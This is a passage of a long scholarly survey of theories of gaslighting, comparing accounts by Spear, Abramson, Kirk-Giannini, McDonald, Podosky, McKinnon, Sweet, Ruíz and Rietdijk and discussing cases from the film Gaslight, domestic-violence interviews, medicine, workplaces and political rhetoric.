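Under Spear's rule, a target can ask whether she has evidence that she judges badly or only a fear of what will happen if she keeps disagreeing. Collier just gives Pat a doubtful look and opens his newspaper, which is no evidence that she is a poor judge of her own life. So Pat has no good reason to distrust herself, and Spear thinks she has a reason to trust Collier less, since behaviour like his normally counts against a person's credibility. The exception is a gaslighter such as Gregory, who may fabricate evidence so well that an objective look at everything the victim knows would still favour him.

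Even then, Spear thinks, the victim may not have to give in. He draws on the philosopher Robert Pasnau, who argues that self-trust is valuable in itself, alongside rationality. If so, someone who disagrees with a peer may give extra weight to how things seem to her, even where an impartial observer would weigh the two opinions equally. This would permit a victim of gaslighting to keep trusting herself despite some contrary evidence.

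Spear doesn't say how much. If the value of self-trust lets Paula hold out against Gregory, it also lets Donna hold out against a husband who is right. The best way to tell the two cases apart in practice is probably by where the evidence comes from. In the Alzheimer's example, the doctors and the family can each check what the other says. Most of Paula's evidence comes from Gregory, although Elizabeth's honest mistake about the lamps seems to confirm it. A target who can find even one informed person outside the gaslighter's influence is therefore in a much better position than one who has to reason her way out alone.

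Paula finds such a person in Brian Cameron. She tells him that she hasn't talked to anyone for a long time and is afraid. He says that he has come to prove she isn't going out of her mind, and that she must answer his questions. After answering them, she says, "At last I can tell this to someone." One explanation of her recovery is that Cameron, a detective, gives her new evidence that she may be a reliable witness by treating her as one.

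Hinchman prefers an explanation based on assurance. A person who tells someone something invites him to trust her, and Hinchman thinks memory involves a similar invitation. When Paula judged that the brooch was in her purse, she invited her later self to rely on that judgement after the details had faded. When nobody trusts her word, she loses her sense of how to trust it herself, and she regains it by talking to a man who believes her. On either explanation, Gregory has good reason to keep visitors out of the house.

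If resistance is sometimes the rational response, a victim who gives in may bear some responsibility for doing so. Spear accepts this only if the victim meets two conditions. She must have enough evidence about herself, the gaslighter and their situation to make it reasonable to keep trusting herself, and she must be psychologically able to recognize and use that evidence. Paula arguably fails the first condition. A woman who grew up with hardly any confidence in her own mind may fail the second, and Spear thinks cases in which the victim couldn't have resisted are probably common. Gaslighting also weakens the ability that the second condition requires, so any responsibility the victim has will tend to shrink over time. Spear adds that the victim's responsibility doesn't reduce the gaslighter's.

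### Threats or reasons

Abramson infers from the gaslighter's use of threats that the target assents because of those threats, not because she trusts his word. Spear replies that threats can instead cloud her assessment of how credible the gaslighter is and how good his reasons are. For example, a woman who is terrified that her fiancé will leave may avoid looking closely at whether he is being fair. The gaslighter also wants the target to change her beliefs, and people most ordinarily do that in response to evidence. Spear finds nothing in Abramson's essay to show why evidence couldn't be the cause here.

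Abramson and Spear also disagree about whether someone can gaslight without making any threat. Abramson treats manipulative threats as an essential part of gaslighting. On that view, Gregory would not be gaslighting Paula if he only hid brooches and acted surprised, and never played on her love for him or her fear of the asylum. Spear sees no reason to exclude this case, and on this point he is surely right, since the word comes from the film. Abramson calls even the original Gregory a caricature, but an unrealistic case can still show that a definition is wrong.

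McDonald (2024), in *Communicative Gaslighting*, likewise treats misrepresentation as central to the standard cases, while accepting that threats can also destroy self-trust. One of McDonald's examples combines misrepresentation with a threat. In Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita*, Charlotte finds a diary in which her husband, Humbert, describes his desire for her young daughter. He tells her that she is crazy and hallucinating and that the diary is a draft of a novel, in which the family's names appear "by mere chance". He also warns her that her accusations will ruin her life, which gives her a motive to believe his story.

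Spear's and Abramson's views can both explain why strangers make poor gaslighters, since the target neither trusts a stranger nor depends on him for anything she is afraid of losing. The two views make different predictions when a person has power over someone who doesn't respect his judgement. An employee who thinks her boss is a fool may agree with everything he says because she needs her salary, but her opinion of herself probably won't change. Spear's view predicts this better than Abramson's does.

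Abramson's account better explains people who avoid evidence, as Norm does in Stark's example. If Norm depended on Robin's respect for his judgment, he would have reason to appear careful, but avoiding evidence makes him look like a bad judge.

Pat's case suggests a way to combine the two. She has little reason to think that Collier understands her life better than she does. If she comes to believe it anyway, it is most likely because she is afraid of losing him and so stops examining what he says. Her trust in his judgement would then be necessary, as Spear argues, but the threat would sustain it. Spear himself thinks most gaslighters probably mix the two methods.

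### Whose word counts

A gaslighter needs his victim to think he is a good judge, whether or not he is one. People acquire this perceived authority in different ways. Spear mentions employers, friends, co-workers and fellow students as well as partners.

Seniority is one reason people trust someone's judgment. *Is My Boss Gaslighting Me?* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Management*, notes that researchers have mostly looked for gaslighting in romantic relationships, though work on the subject suggests that it also occurs elsewhere. Suppose a manager tells a new employee that she has confused two deadlines again. She assumes he knows the schedule, because managers usually do. He can also dismiss her, so it is hard to tell whether she agrees out of trust or caution. If she tells her sister that evening that she is becoming forgetful, he has undermined her trust in herself, whereas if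 she says he is lying, he has only silenced her at work.

A whole group can grant authority to its leaders in this way. In George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, which McDonald also discusses, the animals have a commandment against sleeping in a bed. The ruling pigs start sleeping in the farmhouse beds and secretly add the words "with sheets" to the commandment on the barn wall. Their spokesman, Squealer, then explains that a bed is just a place to sleep in, so a pile of straw is a bed too. The animals doubt their memories when they see the altered wall, and Squealer's explanation makes them doubt whether they ever understood the word "bed".

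Someone close to the target has authority about the target herself. A husband has often seen his wife tired, upset or forgetful when nobody else was there, and she assumes he wants what is best for her. A stranger with a degree in psychology would have neither advantage. McDonald notes that domestic abusers exploit this trust to trap their victims. A woman who no longer believes she can make sense of the world by herself comes to depend on the man who convinced her she can't. A gaslighter's authority can also be narrow. The relapsed drinker in Manne's example was an authority only on his own past trauma, but that was enough for him to explain away his slurred speech.

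Doctors have authority because of their expertise, and patients usually have good reason to accept it. The Harvard Gazette's *You went to the doctor and came out feeling worse* (2025) describes patients with long Covid or irritable bowel syndrome, conditions that tests often fail to detect or explain. A doctor may tell such a patient that he can't find a cause, or suggest that the illness is all in her head. He knows far more than she does about the tests but not about whether she is in pain, and she may not distinguish between the two when a doctor is doubting her.

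The Polyphony's *Whose Body is it Anyway?* (2025) defends the phrase "medical gaslighting" for cases like this. The phrase need not imply that the doctor means harm, but it captures how disorienting his disbelief is for patients, who have little power in the consulting room and end up doubting their own reality. The psychologist Alexandra Fuss tells the Harvard Gazette that using the word where nobody intends harm leaves too little room for compassion towards doctors, who are often under pressure from heavy caseloads. Barnes (2023), in *Trust, Distrust, and 'Medical Gaslighting'*, thinks that people tend to apply the concept too widely, and recommends a general theory of trust as a better guide to when one person should believe another.

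By Spear's definition, an overworked doctor who sincerely misjudges a patient isn't gaslighting her, because he isn't trying to control her. Yet because she trusts him, as Paula trusts Gregory, she may end up just as unsure of what she feels. Hill (2024) explains in *Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement* that, on Kirk-Giannini's theory, the target must trust the speaker enough to give significant weight to what she is told, but the speaker need not be trying to gain anything by it.

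## Gaslighting without an intention to manipulate

Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, argues that an exchange is gaslighting because of the choice the speaker's words force on the listener, whether or not the speaker means to manipulate her. If he is right, even an overworked doctor who sincerely misjudges a patient's pain may be gaslighting her.

### A choice between two losses

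When Bella's husband tells her in the play that she is wrong about the gas lamps, she must doubt either her own mind or him, and doubting him will probably destroy their marriage. Kirk-Giannini connects this dilemma with the harm gaslighting does. A woman who believes her husband in this situation loses much of her access to knowledge, and with it her ability to manage independently.

Any disagreement forces a milder version of this choice. If a colleague says that the meeting is on Thursday and you thought it was on Wednesday, you have to change your mind or decide that he is wrong. So Kirk-Giannini's 2023 definition, which Hill sets out in full, has four conditions. The speaker must intend to tell the listener something. The listener must know, and the speaker must be in a position to know, that if it is true, she has good reason to think she lacks some basic competence, such as the ability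 to see or remember things properly. The speaker must not know that what he says is true, and must not know that she lacks the competence. Finally, she must give his word significant weight. ("Know" here is short for believing something correctly and with as much justification as knowledge takes.)

Elizabeth, the cook in the film, seems to meet all four conditions. She tells Paula that Paula is imagining things, and if Paula were imagining footsteps every night, she would have good reason to doubt her hearing. Elizabeth is wrong, and Paula takes her seriously. By this definition Elizabeth gaslights Paula, although she is honest and has nothing to gain. Manipulation, prejudice and power aren't part of the definition. The only intention it requires is to tell somebody something, though even that could exclude speakers that may have no intentions, such as AI systems that talk with very many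 people.

### Skeptical Peers

Kirk-Giannini's most important example comes from a 2010 post on the blog *What Is It Like to Be a Woman in Philosophy?* The writer had left one field of philosophy in graduate school after a long series of small incidents. When she told her fellow students that she felt ostracized or ignored because of her gender, they asked for examples. She gave some, and they went through each one to "demonstrate" (the quotation marks are hers) that she had misinterpreted what happened or overreacted. Philosophers call the case Skeptical Peers. Abramson built her theory of gaslighting on eight central cases, including this one.

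The post contains nothing about what the other students wanted. Readers call it gaslighting without asking, and they still do if we stipulate that nobody wanted to control or undermine the woman. Kirk-Giannini adds in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence* (2025) that arguing with her out of sheer contrariness would not excuse the students. He infers that the intentions Abramson looks for are common in gaslighting but not necessary for it. He says the same about a woman whose colleagues dismiss her account of sexual harassment at work, since people can be dismissive without being manipulative.

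Skeptical Peers is weaker evidence than it looks, because readers hear the story only from the student, who uses quotation marks to signal that her peers were wrong. Suppose she thought the professor had ignored her in a seminar, but a recording showed him ignoring everyone. If the peers had been there and noticed this, they would have been right about the incident and had good grounds, so Kirk-Giannini wouldn't call their correction gaslighting. Readers reach their verdict without checking either the peers' motives or facts that his own definition requires, so the verdict can't show by itself that motives are irrelevant. The version with the contrary students is better evidence because it changes only the motive.

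### Hill's case about statistics

Kirk-Giannini originally required gaslighting to threaten a *basic* competence so that arguments between experts would not count. One palaeontologist can tell another that her view of what killed the dinosaurs is implausible without gaslighting her. Someone who finds a mistake in a physicist's long calculation about lasers doesn't cast doubt on any of her basic abilities.

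Hill starts by asking whether the student in Skeptical Peers could be gaslighting her peers. In a variant called Skeptical Peers II, the student relies on her own experience, her peers apply statistical reasoning to what she describes, and each side takes the other's word seriously. If she is mistaken about the discrimination, she is telling them something false which suggests that they can't recognize discrimination when they hear about it. That looks like gaslighting by the student. Hardly anyone writing on the subject would accept this result, since some think gaslighting requires an aim she doesn't have, and others think only the more powerful can gaslight the less powerful. Hill suggests that Kirk-Giannini could reply that the student hasn't called any basic competence into question, because the peers are using advanced statistics.

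But Skeptical Peers III is a problem for this reply. In this case, the student supports her complaint with complicated statistics as well as her examples, and her peers know that she is right. They tell her that she has misunderstood the statistics, and that women have all the basic abilities but only men can do this kind of advanced reasoning. She is distressed and begins to wonder whether they are right. Hill thinks the peers are obviously gaslighting her, but by the 2023 definition they aren't, because they don't challenge her basic abilities.

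Hill defends this verdict with Kirk-Giannini's own argument about missing details. The blog post leaves out which ability the peers questioned, just as it leaves out what they wanted. If the blogger later added that the peers had told her women can't do advanced statistics, nobody would withdraw the judgement that they had gaslit her.

Kirk-Giannini accepts the objection. He considers replying that a useful definition needn't fit every intuition, but decides that this wouldn't explain why the statistics case seems so clearly to be gaslighting. Instead he deletes both occurrences of the word "basic" from his definition. He now asks whether the speaker's claim is a "strong challenge" to the listener's competence in some area, meaning that, if true, it would be good evidence that she lacks that competence. The claim that women can't do advanced statistics is as strong a challenge as there can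 be, because if it were true, it would follow that the student couldn't do advanced statistics.

### The vase, the dinosaurs and the smirk

Without the word "basic", Kirk-Giannini needs another way to exclude ordinary disagreements. He tries his new test on three examples. In the first, someone is looking at a large yellow vase in ideal conditions, and another person tries to convince her that it is blue. Kirk-Giannini counts this as gaslighting because people with working eyes don't normally make such mistakes, so even one would be good evidence that something was wrong with her vision.

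The palaeontologist, by contrast, could be excellent at her work and still be wrong about the dinosaurs, perhaps because she missed a subtle flaw in a research paper or relied slightly too much on one source of evidence. If a colleague calls her view implausible, that gives her little reason to think she is a bad palaeontologist, just as one mistake in a hard sum is poor evidence that someone can't do arithmetic.

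In the last example, Professor Plum smirks at two colleagues during a department talk. One thinks Plum has a devastating objection to the speaker's theory. The other insists that Plum has stolen another bottle of the wine meant for the reception. People's expressions are usually easy to read, but this smirk is ambiguous, so misreading it would not be a sign of incompetence.

These verdicts seem right, and they explain why the most striking cases of gaslighting involve eyesight and memory, even though other abilities can be targets. The revision also deals with the student who seemed to gaslight her peers, because telling them that they have misjudged her examples gives them little reason to think they are bad at statistics.

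What the speaker says can matter more than the subject. If the peers in the statistics case had said only that her reasoning must have gone wrong somewhere, Kirk-Giannini thinks they would have been bullshitting rather than gaslighting. (The philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses "bullshit" for talk that is indifferent to the truth.) In the case of Dan and Nora, "You've been mixing things up for weeks" is a strong challenge to her memory, while "I never said that" is a weak one, because people with good memories often misremember a remark from last Sunday.

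Kirk-Giannini leaves open what makes a challenge strong. One natural answer is to compare how often competent and incompetent people make the mistake in question. Suppose there is initially a 1 percent chance that a woman lacks some ability. If competent people get a long calculation wrong a tenth of the time and incompetent people get it wrong half the time, one error raises the chance that she is incompetent to about 5 percent. If people with good eyesight mistake a yellow vase for a blue one once in ten thousand times and people with faulty eyesight do so a tenth of the time, one such mistake raises the chance that her eyesight is faulty to about 91 percent. These invented figures show how a single mistake can be weak evidence that she lacks an ability in one case and strong evidence in another.

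This answer makes Skeptical Peers harder to classify, because most of the student's incidents were probably a bit like Plum's smirk. A professor who didn't call on her may not have seen her hand. If she was wrong about that, her mistake is only weak evidence that she reads people badly. But her peers explained away one example after another. Suppose there were twelve independent examples, and that each mistake is one and a half times as likely for someone who reads people badly as for someone who reads them well. If the chance that she reads people badly started at 1 percent, it rises to about 57 percent. So Kirk-Giannini can still say that the peers gaslit her, but he has to treat the whole conversation as one challenge rather than judging each remark separately.

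The twelve explanations may not be independent, however. If the peers all assume that women are too sensitive, that assumption could be behind all twelve. The student would then have much less reason to doubt herself than twelve independent explanations would give her, but she may have no way of finding this out.

### Doubting one's concepts

How much a remark unsettles someone also depends on who she is and what others have told her. Podosky (2020), in *Gaslighting, First- and Second-Order*, counts words as gaslighting if they tend to make a listener doubt her ability to interpret the world, and distinguishes two ways they can do this.

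In an example of Podosky's that McDonald retells, a woman reports that a man brushed against her bottom, and a colleague answers in good faith, "I'm sure it was innocent." They agree about what sexual harassment is but disagree about whether this was a case of it. Podosky calls this first-order gaslighting. In second-order gaslighting, the colleague accepts her account of what happened but rejects her concept of sexual harassment, for instance by saying, "That's not sexual harassment. It's so trivial." Second-order gaslighting could do more lasting damage, because a woman who decides that she doesn't know what harassment is may hesitate over every later case, not just doubt her reading of this one.

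Podosky thinks that much second-order gaslighting is unintentional and often depends on facts about the speaker's surroundings. On this view, a sincere remark counts as gaslighting only if the listener is especially likely to doubt herself because she belongs to a socially marginalized group. So "I'm sure it was innocent" could be gaslighting when the colleague says it to a woman who has heard such replies for years, but a harmless mistake when he says it to someone people have always been ready to believe. Engelhardt (2023), in *Some Reflections on Gaslighting and Language Games*, adds that the ordinary norms of conversation can make gaslighting seem an appropriate reply when people with little social power report systemic injustice. If so, gaslighting could be common even among people who wish them well.

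Under Podosky's definition, the colleague could have gaslit the woman even if she shrugged off his remark. *Workplace gaslighting*, an article on organizational research, likewise separates the act of gaslighting from the experience of being gaslit. Other philosophers put more emphasis on whether the gaslighting succeeds. Rosenhagen's *Gaslighting as Normative Manipulation* (2026) proposes what its subtitle calls a "norm-relative success account".

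### Lying without aiming at self-doubt

McDonald takes a position between Abramson's and Kirk-Giannini's. She defines a gaslighter as someone who intentionally misrepresents something in a way that functions to undermine the target's trust in herself. He has to know that he is misrepresenting it, but he need not want her to doubt herself. This fits Manne's example of the man who relapsed into drinking, knew why his speech was slurred, and blamed past trauma instead. McDonald can call this gaslighting because he lied and the lie tended to make his partner distrust what she had noticed. Abramson could call it gaslighting only if he had a hidden wish to destroy her judgement. McDonald doesn't give a precise test for when a remark has this function, but says that such remarks typically include an accusation that the target is defective, for example crazy or paranoid.

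McDonald is mainly interested in gaslighting about language, as when Squealer tells the other animals what "bed" means. Dan could do this too, by admitting that he said he would pay the rent but claiming that he was obviously joking. Nora could then trust her memory of Sunday, but she would have to wonder whether she can tell a promise from a joke.

McDonald's own example of this move begins at a 2016 news conference, where Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, said he hoped Russia could find 30,000 missing emails of his opponent, Hillary Clinton. He later said that he had spoken "in jest and sarcastically", and that any objective observer could tell. McDonald thinks the request was serious, because Trump's tone was serious and the audience didn't laugh, and concludes that the later explanation encouraged people who had understood him correctly to doubt their ability to interpret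 speech.

Listeners can do the same thing to speakers. A man may understand that a woman is claiming there is sexism in her office, yet treat what she says as an outburst of frustration so he doesn't have to consider whether it is true. Someone else may pretend a clear speech was gibberish. McDonald thinks the speaker in both cases may start to wonder whether she expressed herself badly. Two people who sincerely disagree about what "torture" means aren't gaslighting each other, because each is saying what they believe.

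Gaslighting about words can also harm people who aren't its targets, whereas Gregory's lies about the lamps don't make anyone else's eyes less trustworthy. People can make promises only because they expect one another to treat "I promise" as a commitment. McDonald argues that if enough speakers say it and then deny having committed themselves to anything, that expectation weakens and promising becomes harder for everyone. A public figure can do this damage faster than a husband, because far more people are listening.

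### Who is to blame

People accused of gaslighting usually take it as a serious moral charge, and McDonald uses this point against Podosky. The colleague who says "I'm sure it was innocent" may have taken reasonable care to learn how such remarks affect women who hear them often. If he was neither negligent nor reckless, he may not deserve blame, even if his remark and many others like it together help to keep women quiet. On McDonald's definition, a person can gaslight someone without having planned to, but only by deliberately misrepresenting something. McDonald allows that there may be other kinds of gaslighting, which deserve a different moral judgement.

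Kirk-Giannini draws a different lesson from unintended gaslighting. He thinks that before people challenge someone's interpretation of her own life, they should ask whether they are in a position to know better than she does what happened to her. If they aren't, they should be cautious. The students in Skeptical Peers apparently didn't do this, and they could be to blame for carelessness even if they meant well.

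Both lessons are compatible if one separates what happened to the victim from what the speaker deserves. If a driver breaks a pedestrian's leg, the pedestrian needs the same treatment whether the driver did it on purpose, was looking at his phone, or had brakes that failed without warning. Similarly, a patient who no longer trusts her sense of pain needs help whether her doctor was malicious, hurried or misled by a faulty test. The doctor's intention changes very little about what happened to her, though it makes a large difference to how angry she should be with him.

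### How anyone could tell

Kirk-Giannini and McDonald both complain that motives are hard to establish. An intention that the gaslighter himself doesn't recognize is even harder to establish, and McDonald gives this as a reason not to include it in the definition of gaslighting.

Kirk-Giannini's and McDonald's own definitions aren't always easier to apply than ones that require an intention to manipulate. To decide whether a group of colleagues gaslit a woman who reported harassment, Kirk-Giannini has to know whether the colleagues were right about what happened and how good their grounds were. If nobody else witnessed the incident, this may be as hard to find out as what the colleagues wanted. McDonald has to know whether a speaker deliberately misrepresented things. If Trump was joking about Russia, he misrepresented nothing when he later said so, and people who disagree about whether he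 was joking will also disagree about whether his later claim was a misrepresentation.

If Nora finds the message in which Dan promised to pay the rent this week, it proves that he was wrong about what he had said. It doesn't prove that he was lying, and it proves even less about whether he wanted her to doubt herself. Outsiders can often establish that someone was wrong but not that he lied, or that he lied but not why. This is an advantage of definitions of gaslighting that don't require a lie or an intention to manipulate.

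Kirk-Giannini's test is especially hard for the target to apply, because she doubts her own judgement and would have to settle whether it is sound before she could tell whether the speaker was gaslighting her. But she can notice the dilemma without settling it. She can see that a conversation about the rent has turned into one about her memory, and that she now has to doubt either herself or Dan. *Are you gaslighting me?*, a philosophical paper on how people react to challenges, suggests that people who have the concept of gaslighting aren't immune to it but can at least name what is happening as unjust. They can also misapply the concept, and someone who calls every correction gaslighting will lose the help of people whose corrections are right.

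Even if the definition of gaslighting doesn't depend on people's motives, she has good reason to find out what they are before deciding what to do. The sincere students might change their minds if she showed them a recording, so arguing with them could be worth the effort. Gregory would hide the recording and tell her that she had never made one.

### Honest correction

Kirk-Giannini doesn't count a serious challenge to a person's competence as gaslighting if the speaker knows what they are talking about. Otherwise, telling a friend that she is too drunk to drive would be gaslighting. When the daughter tells her father that his memory is going, she confronts him with the same painful choice that a gaslighter would. But she isn't gaslighting him if she is right and has good grounds, such as months of missed appointments and a doctor's diagnosis.

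If the daughter bases her warning on a single lost set of keys, she gaslights her father by Kirk-Giannini's definition, provided he takes her seriously, even if he happens to be ill and her guess is right. This fits Kirk-Giannini's advice to be careful, though it sounds harsh, because she could have frightened a healthy man in the same way.

A daughter can have excellent grounds for believing that her father's memory is failing and still be wrong, for example because the clinic mixed up two patients' results. Kirk-Giannini's definition makes her a gaslighter too, because her belief is false. This is much harder to accept, since she has done everything anyone could ask of her. McDonald's definition gives the better result that she isn't a gaslighter, because she hasn't misrepresented anything on purpose.

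Kirk-Giannini could solve the problem by exempting everyone who has good enough grounds, whether or not they turn out to be right. The careful daughter would then be exempt, but the students who explained away every example on little evidence would not. Elizabeth might also be exempt, since she knows that the attic is boarded up. A doctor who wrongly dismisses a patient's pain but has good reason to trust his tests would be exempt too. The change would exempt some people whom Kirk-Giannini may want to count as gaslighters, but it would match how most people judge someone who gives a careful warning and turns out to be mistaken.

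Kirk-Giannini's definition also misses some cases of gaslighting. Suppose a carer steals money from an old woman whose memory really is failing, and tells her she must have spent it and forgotten. He is lying to exploit her self-doubt. But he knows that her memory is poor, and the definition exempts speakers who know that the listener lacks the competence in question. Kirk-Giannini could reply that the woman still keeps track of her money quite well, and that the carer is gaslighting her about that narrower ability. But if she can't do even that, the definition excludes the carer, although he is doing to her almost exactly what Gregory does to Paula. It excludes Delilah's husband for the same reason, although he would have told his wife that she was ill even if she had been well.

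The two problems suggest that whether a speaker is honest and has good reason for what he says matters more than whether he is right about the listener's abilities. The carer is gaslighting the old woman because he is lying to her about the money, however bad her memory is. The daughter isn't gaslighting her father, because she believes what she tells him and has good reason to. People who are sincere but careless, like the students, fall between the two. They can cause the same self-doubt as a liar, and it seems reasonable to say they have gaslit someone, as long as this isn't taken to prove they meant to do it.

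The daughter can also ask the clinic to repeat the test, which would be foolish for a gaslighter to do. If the clinic mixed up the results, she and her father will both find out, and he will regain his confidence.

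## Gaslighting as an effect of unequal social power

When two people disagree about what happened, listeners tend to believe the one with higher social standing, and in time the other person may come to believe that version too. Some philosophers and sociologists think this explains gaslighting better than the gaslighter's aims or wording do. In the film *Gaslight*, Gregory has influence over Paula because she loves him, but also because they live in Victorian London, where people readily believe a calm man who says his wife is unstable.

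### Victoria's complaint

In 2017 the philosopher Rachel McKinnon gave an example adapted from a real case. Victoria, a trans woman, is at her department's holiday party. Her colleague James tells a funny story about how she was once too absorbed in talking about her work to notice something about his house. He refers to her as a man five times while telling it.

Victoria complains to her colleague Susan about something James said. She thinks of Susan as an ally (a member of a more powerful group who supports people in a less powerful one). Susan is sure that Victoria misheard, because she thinks Victoria is on edge and expects such things, and because James has won a university diversity award and has supported Victoria in the past. Victoria replies that he has said it several times in recent months, most recently in his office two weeks ago. Susan answers that she has never heard him say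 it.

McKinnon sees this as testimonial injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term, because prejudice leads Susan to trust Victoria's word too little. Susan draws on a stereotype of trans women as overemotional, and on the assumption that emotional people are poor observers. She also trusts James too much, since he could have earned his award and still have said "he" at the party.

Susan has never heard James do it, but that is also weak evidence that he hasn't. Suppose he has done it four times and Susan is present for one in ten of his conversations with Victoria. The chance that she missed all four is about 66 percent. Victoria was there every time, and McKinnon adds that a trans woman is more practised than her colleagues at noticing this kind of remark and knows better how much it hurts. McKinnon accepts that Susan may suspend judgement rather than believe Victoria on the spot,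 but says Susan shouldn't respond straight away with doubts or question Victoria as if she were a suspect.

Prejudiced disbelief doesn't always make a person doubt herself. If Susan had decided that Victoria was lying, Victoria would have lost an ally but would still have trusted her ears. "You misheard him" is more dangerous because Victoria could come to believe it, since she went to Susan as someone she trusts. If she does, she also has to wonder whether she misheard James in the office for the same reason she misheard him at the party. A second colleague who shares the stereotype may then tell her the same thing, which will look to her like independent confirmation.

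Her natural reaction makes this worse. People who aren't believed get angry or upset, and listeners who think emotion clouds judgement then believe them even less. McKinnon gives an example from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, in which Marge Sherwood rightly accuses Tom Ripley of a crime. She is crying and hitting him, and Herbert Greenleaf treats her as just another distraught woman and leads her away. If Victoria stopped eating lunch with her colleagues, she could avoid such scenes, but she would see less of anyone who might confirm what she heard. In the 2017 interview *Gaslighting, PTSD and Testimonial Injustice with Rachel McKinnon*, McKinnon also claims that gaslighting can lead to a type of post-traumatic stress disorder.

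McKinnon calls Susan's reply gaslighting whether or not Victoria ends up doubting herself. Abramson's point that disbelief from strangers on the internet never made her doubt her own mind counts against defining the term this broadly. But Susan isn't a stranger, and a reply like hers could easily make Victoria doubt herself.

### Women in violent relationships

McKinnon worked from a single case. *The Sociology of Gaslighting* (Sweet, 2019) draws on interviews with 43 women from domestic violence support groups in and around Chicago. Most interviews lasted two to four hours. Seventeen of the women were Latina, thirteen white and eleven Black. Twelve had been undocumented immigrants during the abuse. All but two named a male partner as their main abuser.

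Sweet, a sociologist, defines gaslighting as a set of attempts to make the other person in an intimate relationship "seem or feel" crazy. These are different harms, but the first can lead to the second. For example, Rosalyn's former partner told their friends and family that she had lost her mind and was following him around. When the two fought on a busy street and the police came, he charmed the officers with the same story, and they arrested her. He repeated it so publicly that Rosalyn began to believe it.

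The abusers often relied on stereotypes about women. Carla's boyfriend said she was inventing her morning sickness to get attention. Luisa's boyfriend made her take his antidepressants, and whenever she wanted to leave him, he blamed her menstrual hormones. Ebony's partner stole her money and told her she had carelessly lost it. Such stereotypes make gaslighting easier because the abuser doesn't have to stage evidence that the woman is unreliable, as Gregory did when he stole a brooch to make Paula doubt herself.

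The women's fear of institutions also helped the men control them. Delma's husband invented stories about immigration officers searching the neighbourhood for her, so she shut herself in the house. Liz's husband pretended to have cancer so that she would stay, faking doctors' appointments and sickness from chemotherapy. She might have exposed him by asking a doctor, but she was undocumented and feared that the authorities would track her through the health-care system.

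Black women more often described gaslighting that involved the police and courts. One of them called the police after her boyfriend assaulted her, and while she was talking to them he asked in a worried voice whether she was blanking out. She had called so often that the officers no longer believed her. Other women's partners used mental health treatment against them. Margaret wanted to see a therapist for what she now thinks was postpartum depression, and her husband said that if she went, he would prove she was "nuts". Adriana spent time in a psychiatric hospital, and her boyfriend treated this as proof that he had been right about her.

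Several women said they preferred physical violence to gaslighting. One sometimes wanted her partner to hit her and get it over with, because the worst part was what he did to her mind. Another woman thought a blow would at least confirm that her partner was abusing her.

These interviews are most useful as evidence that a woman's social position affects what an abuser can do to her. For example, a man can't threaten a citizen with deportation, and if the police readily believe a woman, they can contradict what he tells her. The interviews can't show how common gaslighting is, because Sweet recruited only women who had sought help for abuse and asked them directly about feeling "crazy". They also can't separate the effect of a stereotype from the effects of fear and isolation, which nearly all the women also described.

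### Families and workplaces

In 2021 Sweet began a broader study, which she described in Scientific American's *How Gaslighting Manipulates Reality*. She advertised on social media for people who thought someone had tried to make them seem or feel crazy, and interviewed 122 of them over six months. Their experiences fell into four settings: domestic violence, relationships with partners who weren't otherwise abusive, families, and institutions (mainly workplaces).

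Selah's case comes from the first setting. She had left her husband and rented her own apartment. He broke in while she was at work, and when she came home he asked what they were having for dinner, as if she had never moved out. He threatened her during the conversation and wouldn't let her leave to buy groceries.

About 30 percent of the people Sweet interviewed named a parent as their main gaslighter. Audrey has attempted suicide, has been hospitalized for mental illness and receives government assistance because she can't work. Her mother calls her lazy and a "drama queen". Audrey doesn't think her mother does this on purpose, but she wonders whether she herself is just whiny, and she puts off treatment.

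Maya asked her boss to stop telling sexual jokes at work, and he said she was overreacting. She resigned and applied for unemployment benefits, saying the workplace was toxic. Her boss, a lawyer, contested the claim in a 500-page document, arguing that the jokes couldn't have offended her because she had laughed at them. Maya was the only nonwhite person in the office, and she felt he was using the stereotype that people of colour are aggressive to present her as a danger to her colleagues.

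Sweet found that in all four settings, gaslighters typically denied what had happened and then turned the accusation back on the victim. They did the most damage when the victim had nobody to offer a different account. People who left quickly generally had friends or relatives who confirmed their view of events. But the volunteers had already decided that someone had gaslit them, and Sweet heard only their side. Her study is therefore useful for learning how victims understand gaslighting, though it does not test well whether gaslighting requires unequal power.

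### Gaslighting by a whole society

Sweet still describes individuals who use social inequality against someone they know. In 2020, the philosopher Elena Ruíz argued against treating gaslighting as a matter of chance encounters between manipulators and victims. She writes about settler colonial societies, such as the United States and Canada, where settlers took Indigenous peoples' land. In her view, these societies subject Indigenous women and women of colour to conditions that wear down their minds and help keep wealth and land with the settlers' descendants. She calls the social and historical arrangements that produce these conditions cultural gaslighting.

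Ruíz borrows her approach from social epidemiology, the study of how living conditions affect who gets ill. If an illness keeps appearing on the same streets, it makes sense to inspect the water supply as well as treat each patient. Ruíz likewise wants reparations that change institutions, because advice on how to spot a manipulator leaves institutions unchanged.

Medicine provides an example. Some clinicians still believe the myth that Black people feel less pain, and treat them accordingly. Suppose a Black woman reports severe pain after giving birth, and her nurse, her doctor and an insurance company employee all tell her it is normal. None of them has to be lying. Replacing the nurse might not help, because the next one could have learned the same myth.

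Something similar can happen to a large audience at once. In 2020, the psychiatrist Ann Crawford-Roberts and her colleagues applied the term "structural gaslighting" to the death of George Floyd, according to Scientific American. People watched a police officer murder him and then heard that he had died of existing medical conditions.

### Three kinds of political rhetoric

Natascha Rietdijk, a philosopher at Tilburg University, examines deliberate political deception in *Post-truth Politics and Collective Gaslighting* and distinguishes three kinds of rhetoric that can make citizens doubt their own judgement.

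Politicians can introduce counternarratives, stories that contradict the accepted account. In July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine and killed everyone on board. As evidence mounted against separatists backed by Russia, the Kremlin claimed at different times that the plane had been full of dead bodies, that it was a fake, that a Ukrainian jet had shot it down, and that the missile wasn't Russian. These stories conflict, so they can hardly all have been meant to convince the same person. Rietdijk thinks they work mainly by confusing people. Someone who hears enough of them may decide she can't tell what is true about the crash, and then wonder what else she has got wrong.

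A second method is to discredit critics. When a Brazilian government agency reported how fast the Amazon rainforest was shrinking, President Jair Bolsonaro fired its head and said the numbers were meant to harm Brazil's reputation. The agency's staff may have remained confident in their figures. Rietdijk is more concerned about citizens who had relied on the agency. If they come to think that it deceived them, they have reason to doubt their ability to choose whom to trust, and they lose a source that could have corrected them.

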